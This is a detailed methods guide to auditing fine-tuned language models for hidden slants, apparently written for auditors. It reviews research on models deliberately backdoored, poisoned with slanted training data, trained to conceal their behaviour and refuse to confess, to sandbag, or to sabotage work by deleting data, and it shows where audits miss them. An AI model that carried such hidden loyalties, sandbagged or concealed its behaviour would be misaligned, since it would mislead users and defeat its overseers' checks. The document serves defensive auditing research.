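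An auditor can also give the model no prompt at all and see what it writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a planted behaviour that appears when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts, and only one was about Harry Potter. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not itself have triggered the behaviour. Nobody reading the texts would have picked out Harry Potter as suspicious.

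Asking the model for a name should work better than giving it no prompt. An auditor could ask both the fine-tuned model and its base model to recommend a bank, an insurer or a newspaper several hundred times each, much as Parikh did with brands, and count the names. If one bank's share rose from 4% in the base model to 30% in the fine-tuned one, it would be an obvious candidate for a substitution test. This wouldn't reveal a bias that affects only how the model describes a company when someone else mentions it.

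### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that questions the model being tested. It can react to answers and try many approaches without a person writing every message. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a widely used open-source example.

The auditor first writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. The agent then writes a system prompt for the model under test, plays the user and simulates any tools that the model tries to use. If the model refuses a request, the agent can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the finished conversation on 36 standard scales, such as deception of the user, and the auditor can add others. The auditor then reads the conversations with the most unusual scores.

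The rewind function is useful for a slant audit. A seed instruction could have the agent pose as a pension fund treasurer, present three banks with equivalent terms and ask for advice. The agent could then rewind to the start and swap the banks' names, as a substitution test within a long conversation.

However, a person still has to come up with the idea to test, such as the pension fund. Anthropic warns that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and that Petri works best with specific instructions. The agent therefore makes a guess easier to test but does little to help produce one. Its messages also differ from those of real users. In one comparison, the agents used the word "curious" 233 times as often. A bias that depends on who is asking may not appear if the simulated user sounds like a chatbot.

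Anthropic has since tried to make the tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to stop models from detecting that they are being tested. The third version has an add-on, Dish, that runs the test with the product's real system prompt and surrounding software, so it can also reveal a preference that comes from the prompt. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make it independent of any AI company. This should make the results more credible when Petri tests Anthropic's own models.

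### Testing the techniques on a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct test of these techniques on models that favour somebody. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. Each model encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf, but only if the user had already shown extreme views that would help him. This behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

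Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. They defined five levels of knowledge, from the bare fact that models can have hidden objectives to full knowledge of the politician and the condition. At each level they used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- starting its answer;
- starting a private "scratchpad" in which the model seemed to plan its answer;
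- having it continue plain text, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to", outside the chat format;
- having it write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each technique used ten prompts, run three times, for a total of 150 results per model at each level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the apparent successes, and Lamerton and Roger checked them by hand.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | Best technique on any one model |
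|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33% |

Knowing the condition did not help the auditor without the politician's name. With the name, direct questions did best, succeeding in 5 of 30 attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, while writing the opening of the model's answer or scratchpad never worked on any of the three models. However, so few successes can't establish a ranking of the techniques.

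Detection was even rarer in three other 7-billion-weight models, which Lamerton and Roger had trained on the planted examples mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary data. With the politician's name, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts on any of these models, although the behaviour still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations that met its conditions.

The zeros depend partly on a strict definition of success. The judge's instructions required answers to identify the politician, the condition and the harmful encouragement together. An answer that gave only the politician's name did not count, although the name is what an auditor most needs at this stage. Lamerton and Roger had a good reason to be strict, because models often make up a loyalty when a question presupposes one. Even with these instructions, the hand check confirmed only 71 of the judge's 106 flags. To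 use partial answers, an auditor could ask the base model the same questions and look for names that only the fine-tuned model gives.

#### The Petri results

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level. Unless the agent was told both the politician and the condition, Petri's scores for the fine-tuned models were much the same as for the original Qwen models. When the agent was told both, hand-checking found the planted behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one.

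But the original 1.5-billion-weight model, which nobody had trained to favour the politician, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. At this level the agent played an angry supporter ready to take extreme action, and a small model may simply go along with a user like that. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model would have seen loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations and reported a loyalty, even though the original model gave such answers more often under the same pressure. This test therefore needs the original model as much as the double comparison does.

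The five scripted techniques had no such problem. They produced no verified success on any of the three original models, even with full knowledge.

#### Swapping in other politicians

To check that the 7-billion-weight model favoured one politician in particular, Lamerton and Roger repeated the scripted audit with four other politicians' names. The model showed the loyalty in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) for the real target and in 2 to 4 of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of the others. A gap between 9 and 4 could easily be chance, so a better comparison is with the four other names combined, which had at most 16 successes in 200 attempts.

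Petri gave a similar result when the agent knew the condition, with higher scores for the real target on three of four scales. When the agent knew only the politician's name, the real target's scores no longer stood out.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible politician and a plausible condition, but they note that the amount of testing grows quickly. With 100 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, an auditor would need 40,000 long conversations, plus the same number with the base model. The easiest way to shorten the list is to ask who would gain from a slant, as when choosing names for a substitution test.

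### How far the results apply to an everyday slant

The samples are small, so a technique that fails in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 11%. The uncertainty is even greater because the 30 attempts came from only ten prompts. The zero success rates are more convincing together, since they cover 1,350 attempts made without the politician's name on three models. But they concern only one behaviour, one politician and one family of models that is now two generations old. AuditBench, a collection of models with various planted behaviours, allows a broader comparison.

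More importantly, an everyday slant, such as describing a bank too kindly, usually appears much more often than the behaviour Lamerton and Roger studied. Their models encouraged violence only when an extremist was asking, so most conversations gave the auditor nothing to find. Yan and colleagues' chatbot was hostile to Joe Biden whoever was asking, so an auditor who happened to include him in a test would soon have had plenty of evidence.

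An everyday slant is harder to recognise, however, because it shows only when text about different names is compared. An investigator agent that reads one conversation at a time could trigger the slant repeatedly and never flag it. Direct questions may also be less useful, because a model that has learned to write "reliable" more often after one company's name may not have learned to state a preference for that company when asked.

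The failure of these audits is therefore strong evidence against relying on conversation to find a narrow, hidden loyalty, but it is little evidence of how often a well-designed comparison would find a common one. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors of models like theirs will probably also need to monitor the training data and examine the model's internals.

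## What the weights and the training data add

When questioning a model doesn't reveal whom it favours, an auditor with more access can examine what fine-tuning changed inside the model or read its training examples. Either can suggest a name to test, and the training data can also show which supplier to ask.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. The double comparison of outputs does this for names the auditor has already chosen. Other methods compare the models' weights, activations or word probabilities, and some of these don't require a list of names.

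Access to the fine-tuned model alone helps less than one might expect. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an investigator agent try to identify the behaviour with different tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, a second language model that wrote many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. No tool that read or altered the model's activations did as well.

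Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, such as reports of fictional evaluations. The other half learned it from conversations that demonstrate it. All of them then received further training to stop them from admitting to it.

#### Keeping the main direction of the weight change

Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tested two methods on these models. The first works on the weights, which a model stores in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix *W*, the auditor subtracts the base model's version from the fine-tuned one:

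Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique, then splits the difference into a sum of simpler matrices:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *σ*₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, *v*, and adds one pattern, *u*, to the output. The number *σ* is the strength of the term, and the strongest comes first. The auditor keeps only that term and adds it to the base model:

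*W*(truncated) = *W*(base) + *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post that details the method, suggests why this might work. In one AuditBench model, most of the difference matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …) / *σ*₁², so a matrix with strengths of 10, 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 120/100, or 1.2, and nearly all of its change lies in one direction. The post suggests that the strongest term contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the effects of later training the model not to admit it. Removing the weaker terms would then leave a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it. The post calls this idea speculative, and its results are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

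In the test, each truncated model answered 15 questions that asked it to reveal any unusual habit. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. With all its fine-tuning, it wrote only that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

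The audit succeeded 85–98% of the time on models trained on documents, but only 18–38% of the time on models trained on conversations. Ordinary prompting succeeded on about 40% of the conversation-trained models, so the audit was no improvement there.

This difference counts against using the method in a slant audit. The document-trained models had been trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, and before the training against confession they admitted to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained ones. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, and it can't make a model describe a habit it never learned to describe. A summariser fine-tuned on flattering summaries was trained only on demonstrations, so it is more like the models on which the method failed. A substitution test on the truncated model might work better than asking for a confession,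 because it doesn't depend on what the model can report about itself.

The method also works poorly when fine-tuning taught several things at once. In the post's test on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI graders reward, keeping one term revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three terms revealed three of them. Commercial fine-tuning usually teaches a task, a format and a tone, so a slant towards one bank is unlikely to be the strongest change.

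All the AuditBench models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. The post leaves open whether truncation works after full fine-tuning.

#### Amplifying the difference in word probabilities

The second method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the difference between the two models while generating text. A simple way to do this is to give each possible next word a probability proportional to

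*p*(fine-tuned) × [*p*(fine-tuned) / *p*(base)]^*α*

where *α* sets how strongly to exaggerate. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of "reliable" after a company's name from 2% to 4%, and the other words have lost probability in proportion. An auditor who reads a few dozen outputs would probably not notice. With *α* = 3, the probability of "reliable" becomes about 26%.

Naphade and colleagues report that adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation. They call it a black-box method because it doesn't use the weights, but the auditor needs the probability of every possible next word, which many commercial services don't provide. The method can also replace the base model with a reference model that is given a prompt about safety. This makes sense for detecting harmful behaviour, which such a prompt should suppress. It is less likely to help with a summariser that is unduly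 favourable to a bank, because a prompt about safety doesn't discourage praise for a bank.

The strength of the exaggeration is hard to set. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if fine-tuning has made a word more likely but still very improbable, raising the strength may make the text incoherent before the word appears.

#### Counting the words that fine-tuning made more likely

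Kocher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the differences on existing text instead of generating new text:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

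They tried this on a model that had the same 52 planted beliefs and had also been trained to hide them. The highest-ranked tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked 8th, and one of the beliefs was that AI graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

The result is impressive for a method that doesn't require guessing what to look for, but the count includes some loose matches. For example, "population" counts as a match for a belief about quoting a country's population in brackets, and "Tech" for one about urging users to follow technological progress. These matches are easy to make with the list of beliefs at hand, but an auditor who saw only the words probably couldn't work out the beliefs.

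The choice of text also affects the results. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which related to a belief about Spanish answers. An auditor of a news summariser should therefore use news articles in every language the product handles.

The most useful result for a slant audit would be a company's or politician's name high on the list. That could happen if the fine-tuning examples mentioned the name unusually often, and it would give the auditor a candidate that was not on any list of likely beneficiaries. But if fine-tuning only made "reliable" more likely after "Ostrel", texts that never mention Ostrel would show little or no trace of the change.

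#### Reading the activations

The activations can also reveal the topic of fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on unrelated text and calculate

*d* = average over the text of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

The auditor can then translate the vector *d* into related words. The auditor can also add *d* to the model's activations while it writes, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on baking cakes may start writing about cakes in reply to an unrelated question.

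Minder and colleagues warn that models with such narrow fine-tuning are unrealistically easy to interpret. The signal weakens when the training data also contain unrelated text, as a commercial data set usually would. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on mixtures ranging from no unrelated text to twice as much unrelated as planted text. They found more relevant words with their word count than with the other method in every mixture.

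Researchers have also trained models to describe their own weight changes. They fine-tune many copies of a model in known ways, then train an add-on that makes each copy describe in plain language what it has learned. The auditor attaches the add-on to a suspect model built on the same base and asks it what changed. Researchers have tried this on hidden behaviours and newly learned knowledge, but only as a proof of concept. A fluent description could be wrong, so any name it mentions would still need a substitution test.

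#### Simpler comparisons and tests of a suspicion

An auditor may not need the model's internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model identified behavioural differences between two models about as well as a method based on internal features, and typically described them in more abstract terms. For slant, a description such as "more favourable to large banks" would be more useful than a list of words.

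Agents can run such comparisons too. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to both models beat agents with only one when the change was subtle. But on a model with a secret behaviour, the agents found differences from the base model and missed the intended one. The post attributes this to the test model. A commercial model will also differ from its base in many harmless ways, however, so an auditor could have the same problem.

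An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it with further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on examples meant to bring out the behaviour. The training makes the behaviour more noticeable in models that already have it than in those that don't, and this difference separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many weights removes the difference, presumably because any model then learns the behaviour from scratch.

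#### Which methods researchers have tested on slant

Most of these tests had little to do with favouring a company or a politician. The main tests of the word count concerned topics such as baking and beliefs about AI graders. AuditBench comes closer, because two of its 14 behaviours are slants towards a particular entity. In one, the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and in the other, it summarises information in ways that promote itself. The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is a related case, but its trigger is the user's identity.

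The tests of truncation and adversarial decoding therefore included some slanted models, but the success rates above combine all 14 behaviours. Truncation did worst on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, as a slant usually does.

The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers also shows that white-box tools are not always better. None of the white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried helped to find it. A black-box tool that had the model write users' messages worked, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

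### Searching the training data

An auditor with the fine-tuning data can look for the examples that caused the bias, but is unlikely to find them by reading examples at random. When Yan and colleagues planted 26 hostile examples about Joe Biden among 52,000, the chatbot's share of negative answers about him rose from 0% to 26%. A random sample of 100 examples from that data set would have a 95% chance of containing none of the 26.

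#### Grouping the examples by name

Grouping the training examples by the names they mention, with all forms of a name combined, makes a planted set much easier to see. In the main experiment by Yan and colleagues, the 520 planted examples were 1% of the data but about 99% of the examples that mentioned Biden, because only 7 of the original examples mentioned him.

The number of training examples that mention a name is a clue to hidden bias if the auditor has a similar data set that shows how often the name normally appears. The clue is weaker in specialised data, because a supplier of banking examples, for instance, has good reasons to mention the largest bank often.

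Next, the auditor scores how each answer portrays the name, after replacing the name with a placeholder as when scoring a model's outputs, and compares the scores with those for similar names. If the data came from several suppliers, the auditor should also compare the scores by supplier. If one supplier's summaries of a bank are glowing and those from two others are ordinary, the difference is worth investigating.

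A clean reference set gives a better comparison. The auditor can make one by having a trusted model answer the same questions, so that the subject matter is identical. Results from the OpenAI model that wrote the planted answers show how much this could help. On 200 test questions about Biden, it gave these answers with and without an instruction to be subtly slanted:

| Instruction | Answers with the intended sentiment, without the instruction | With the instruction |
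|---|---|---|
| Be subtly more negative | 0.5% | 44% |
| Be subtly more positive | 86.5% | 98% |

The planted training examples were probably similar, because the same model wrote them with the same instructions. If so, more than half of the "hostile" examples were not negative overall, and most of the flattering ones looked like ordinary answers. Someone who judged each example separately would have missed many of them. But with groups of 520, the difference between 98% and 86.5% is about seven standard errors.

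The number of neutral examples also matters. In another experiment, hostile examples made up 0.5% of the data, and the chatbot gave negative answers about Biden 44.5% of the time. Adding an equal number of neutral examples about him reduced this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many reduced it to 13%. Twenty hostile examples about a bank are therefore more worrying if the data contains 25 examples about that bank than if it contains 500.

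The auditor should also apply the rubric items used on the model's outputs to the training examples. The most direct confirmation is to retrain the model without the suspicious examples and repeat the substitution test. If the slant shrinks, those examples helped cause it.

#### Why a quality filter can let praise through

Developers often remove poor examples before fine-tuning, and in 2023 Yan and colleagues tested whether this would also remove planted ones. They had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example and kept those above a threshold, which left about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, or 18%. In every case, planted examples made up 1% of the data before filtering. The last column below gives GPT-4's quality rating, from 1 to 10, for answers that the OpenAI model wrote to similar questions when told to include that slant.

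| Planted slant | Planted share after filtering | Planted examples left, out of 520 | Quality of answers with this slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, favourable | 1.14% | about 106 | 7.2 |
| Abortion, favourable | 0.90% | about 83 | 6.9 |
| Abortion, hostile | 0.70% | about 64 | 6.7 |
| Joe Biden, hostile | 0.15% | about 14 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI, favourable | 0.13% | about 12 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI, hostile | 0.03% | about 3 | 4.7 |

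The filter removed nearly all the hostility to Biden. It also removed about 80% of the praise for him, but it removed 82% of the ordinary examples, so the share of planted praise rose.

Yan and colleagues then trained new chatbots on the filtered data. The planted effect fell to about the level of a clean model for both slants on OpenAI and for hostility to Biden. Filtering also reduced praise for Biden and both slants on abortion, but less successfully. Praise for Biden may have fallen because the new chatbot was trained on about 106 planted examples instead of 520, even though they made up a higher share of its training data.

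The filter works because each planted answer follows a hidden instruction, such as to be negative about Biden, that the training example doesn't include. The answer doesn't quite fit the visible question, so the rater marks it down. Planted praise for Biden fits better because most ordinary answers about him were already positive.

However, the filter caught nearly all the praise for OpenAI, and that praise lowered the quality of the answers more. Across the six slants, more planted examples survived when the slanted answers scored higher for quality, except for a near tie between praise for OpenAI and hostility to Biden. These six cases suggest, but can't prove, that a quality filter catches a slant only to the extent that the slant makes the answers worse. If so, subtle favouritism would be the hardest slant to filter out.

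Yan and colleagues added a request to avoid bias to every question they put to the finished chatbot. The request had almost no effect on the slants in sentiment, so it could not replace filtering.

#### Having a judge model look for suspicious examples

A judge model can look directly for signs that a conversation was planted, rather than rate its quality. Three of Lamerton and Roger's models were trained on a mixture of planted and ordinary conversations. To test this approach, they drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

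| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Planted conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find, not because the judge got worse at recognising them. It gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample, so the proportion of false alarms rose as the number of planted conversations fell. The judge probably also missed more than half of the planted ones. Some of those may have been conversations in which the model refuses to help, which Lamerton and Roger included to keep the loyalty narrow.

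If the slant were rarer, the judge would raise far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are planted, and the judge flags 40% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 40 planted examples and about 2,000 ordinary ones. Grouping the flagged examples by the names they mention would help, because 40 examples about the same regional bank would stand out among 2,000 false alarms.

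Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for their data, in which the planted conversations encouraged violence. It wouldn't work for a summary that describes a vacuum cleaner slightly too favorably, because no judge would call that concerning. Finding that kind of slant in training data takes the same rubric items and comparisons across names as auditing the model's outputs.

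Even a thorough search of the training data cannot rule out bias in a model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that data that never mention an entity can still pass on a preference for it.

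## Testing the audit itself

When an audit finds no slant, either the model has none or the audit missed it. To tell which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the procedure finds a slant that is known to be there. The auditor also needs the procedure's false-alarm rate, since a procedure that flags every model will catch all the slanted ones without distinguishing them from the others.

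### Blind trials

Researchers test audits with blind trials called auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Blinding matters because someone who knows the answer can find support for it almost anywhere, as with the loose word matches in the model-diffing tests.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, the same 52 beliefs as in the model-diffing tests. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why. The model also exploited errors it hadn't practised on, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

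Four teams investigated the model, and three of them also had a sample of its training data. After an open investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality and wrote the openings of its answers for it, which sometimes led it to mention that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The successful teams used such techniques to find the few training documents that described the errors, and got the full list from them. The best team, using one researcher, found the documents in 90 minutes by looking for features that were active on a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors".

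Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. The autoencoder did better when the search started from an omelette recipe that included chocolate. A text search returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors.

This trial is weak evidence about slant audits, because the successful teams relied on documents that explained the fault. A supplier who wants flattering summaries of a bank has no reason to write such documents. Only one team lacked the data, so it is also hard to separate the effect of access from differences between the teams.

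### The open replication

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the trial. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in much the same way and released the model with its training data. Anyone can now try an auditing tool on it and check whether the tool's findings are correct.

The auditing tools also performed differently in the replication. In the original model, having the model write the user's messages revealed something about reward model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. In the new model, both rates dropped to nearly zero after the training in concealment. A sparse autoencoder found one feature that was active when the model exploited many of the different errors. But the researchers didn't run a blind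 trial, and say they are unsure whether an auditing team would have worked out the objective from that feature.

### Trials that include clean models

In the 2025 trial, the teams had one model and knew something was wrong with it, so they could not accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made that error possible. Sandbagging means scoring lower on a test than one could. The red team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

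After 160 person-hours, the blue team had caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three clean models. The distracting habits made ordinary results look suspicious. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. If the trial had contained only the sandbaggers, the first result would have looked like a 50% success rate.

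A later trial went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two clean versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor, given two hours with the results, classified all five models correctly.

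The agent's own scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but their effect disappeared in the averages. The human found those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The choice of clean model also mattered. Both clean versions misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who compared all five only with the released model would have had reason to suspect them all. A clean model is a fair comparison only if it has had similar fine-tuning.

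Five correct answers are too few to show that an audit is reliable. If an audit catches all three faulty models and clears both clean ones, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37% and its false-alarm rate as high as 78% (one-sided 95% limits). To show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, an auditor would have to clear 29 clean models without a mistake.

### AuditBench

Human teams can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. AuditBench, introduced in the previous section, avoids this problem by using an investigator agent that starts afresh each time. For each of the benchmark's 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models, one for each pairing of a data type (documents or conversations) with a method of teaching concealment. The weaker method rewarded answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

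The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had either ordinary chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools, for 13 set-ups in all. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat, and a second model writing many text fragments for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
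| Chat, and a second model setting up many situations in which the suspect writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second model writing many openings for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of those three techniques, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the results of a Petri audit with its standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Chat and a vector that pushes the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

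The three best tools each produce 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than chat, partly because it rarely used them. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty vector hurt results because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

How a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group. The best tool overall succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. The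 four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. A slanted summariser resembles the conversation-trained models more closely.

The score also doesn't penalise the nine or ten wrong guesses in each run, so AuditBench measures how often an agent can name the behaviour but gives no false-alarm rate.

#### The behaviours closest to a slant

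The behaviours that favour someone range from easy to very hard to detect. Self-promotion appears in ordinary answers, and the agent found it reliably by chatting. Favouritism towards Russia appears only in some policy discussions, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary chat often failed to bring it out. Flattery of Anthropic's researchers was nearly invisible until the model itself wrote messages as one of those researchers.

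Another behaviour is a slant against AI regulation, which the model expresses as scepticism whenever specific legislation comes up. On the document-trained model with the weaker concealment, the agent identified this slant in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 15 of 16 with the varied text fragments, and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's activations in words. Chat alone apparently fails on slants like this because the agent doesn't happen to raise the right subject.

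#### Newer tools on the same models

Later work shows how much a score depends on the models and behaviours tested. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with it, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool in the table above has 58.0%, probably because Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected a fault in some of the models and rerun the tests, so the add-on's lead may have shrunk or vanished. On the open replication, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the aim behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports success rates from zero to nearly perfect for this kind of add-on across seven other hidden behaviours.

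Even the honesty vector may be worth retesting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived it from different examples, applied it differently and reported success rates of 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version. Those figures cover only document-trained models.

### Auditing a known slant and a clean model beside the suspect

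None of these success rates applies directly to an audit of a particular summariser, with its own names, articles and judge model. The auditor can measure the audit's reliability by running it on two more models at the same time, one with a known slant and one clean:

1. Choose the smallest slant worth finding, such as a 10-point rise in positive summaries of one bank.
2. Fine-tune two copies of the suspect's base model on ordinary examples of the same task. Add slanted examples about some other bank to one copy's data, and the same number of neutral examples about that bank to the other's.
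3. Have a colleague who knows the name run a substitution test on both copies, and adjust the training until the slant is about 10 points in one and absent in the other.
4. Have the colleague remove the labels and hand over all three models in random order.
5. Run the whole audit on each model, and write down how likely each is to be slanted before seeing the labels.

The colleague's check in step 3 matters because training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, and failing to find a slant that isn't there doesn't show whether the audit works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used only the smaller AuditBench models that clearly showed their intended behaviour when compared with the original Qwen3-14B. Seven qualified, and the models trained for favouritism towards Russia and for self-promotion were not among them.

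The two copies should differ only in the slant. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a fault in AuditBench that had introduced another difference. About 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so those models sometimes wrote the user's next message after their own. A tool that detected only these extra messages would have separated the altered models from clean ones without finding any hidden behaviour.

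A clean model can also have the behaviour already. Anthropic tested Bloom, its tool for measuring a user-specified behaviour, by comparing ordinary Claude models with versions whose system prompt induced one of ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. Without the ordinary model for comparison, the auditor would have attributed the self-promotion to the system prompt.

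One pair of models shows little, so the auditor should repeat the exercise with other names and sizes of slant. Suppose the results are:

| Models | Audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known slant of 20 points | 10 | 9 |
| Known slant of 10 points | 10 | 4 |
| Clean | 10 | 1 |

Suppose also that before the audit, the auditor puts the chance that the suspect has a 20-point slant at 20%, and that the only alternative is no slant. If the audit doesn't flag the suspect, the chance falls to

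(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

For a 10-point slant, the same calculation gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 14%

The audit has nearly ruled out the larger slant but has barely changed the odds of the smaller one. Without testing the audit on known slants, the auditor would have no basis for either estimate.

An auditor who can't fine-tune models can use a system prompt to make an ordinary model favour a bank, as Anthropic did with its quirks. This tests the inputs and the scoring well, though a prompted slant may be more obvious than a trained one. A simpler test, which checks only the judge model, is to rewrite 50 of the suspect model's summaries to favour a bank, mix them with the rest and count how many the judge flags.

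### What a null result permits

Suppose the auditor is counting something that either happens or doesn't, such as a chatbot recommending the suspected bank without a reason, and it never happens in *n* independent outputs. The highest true rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

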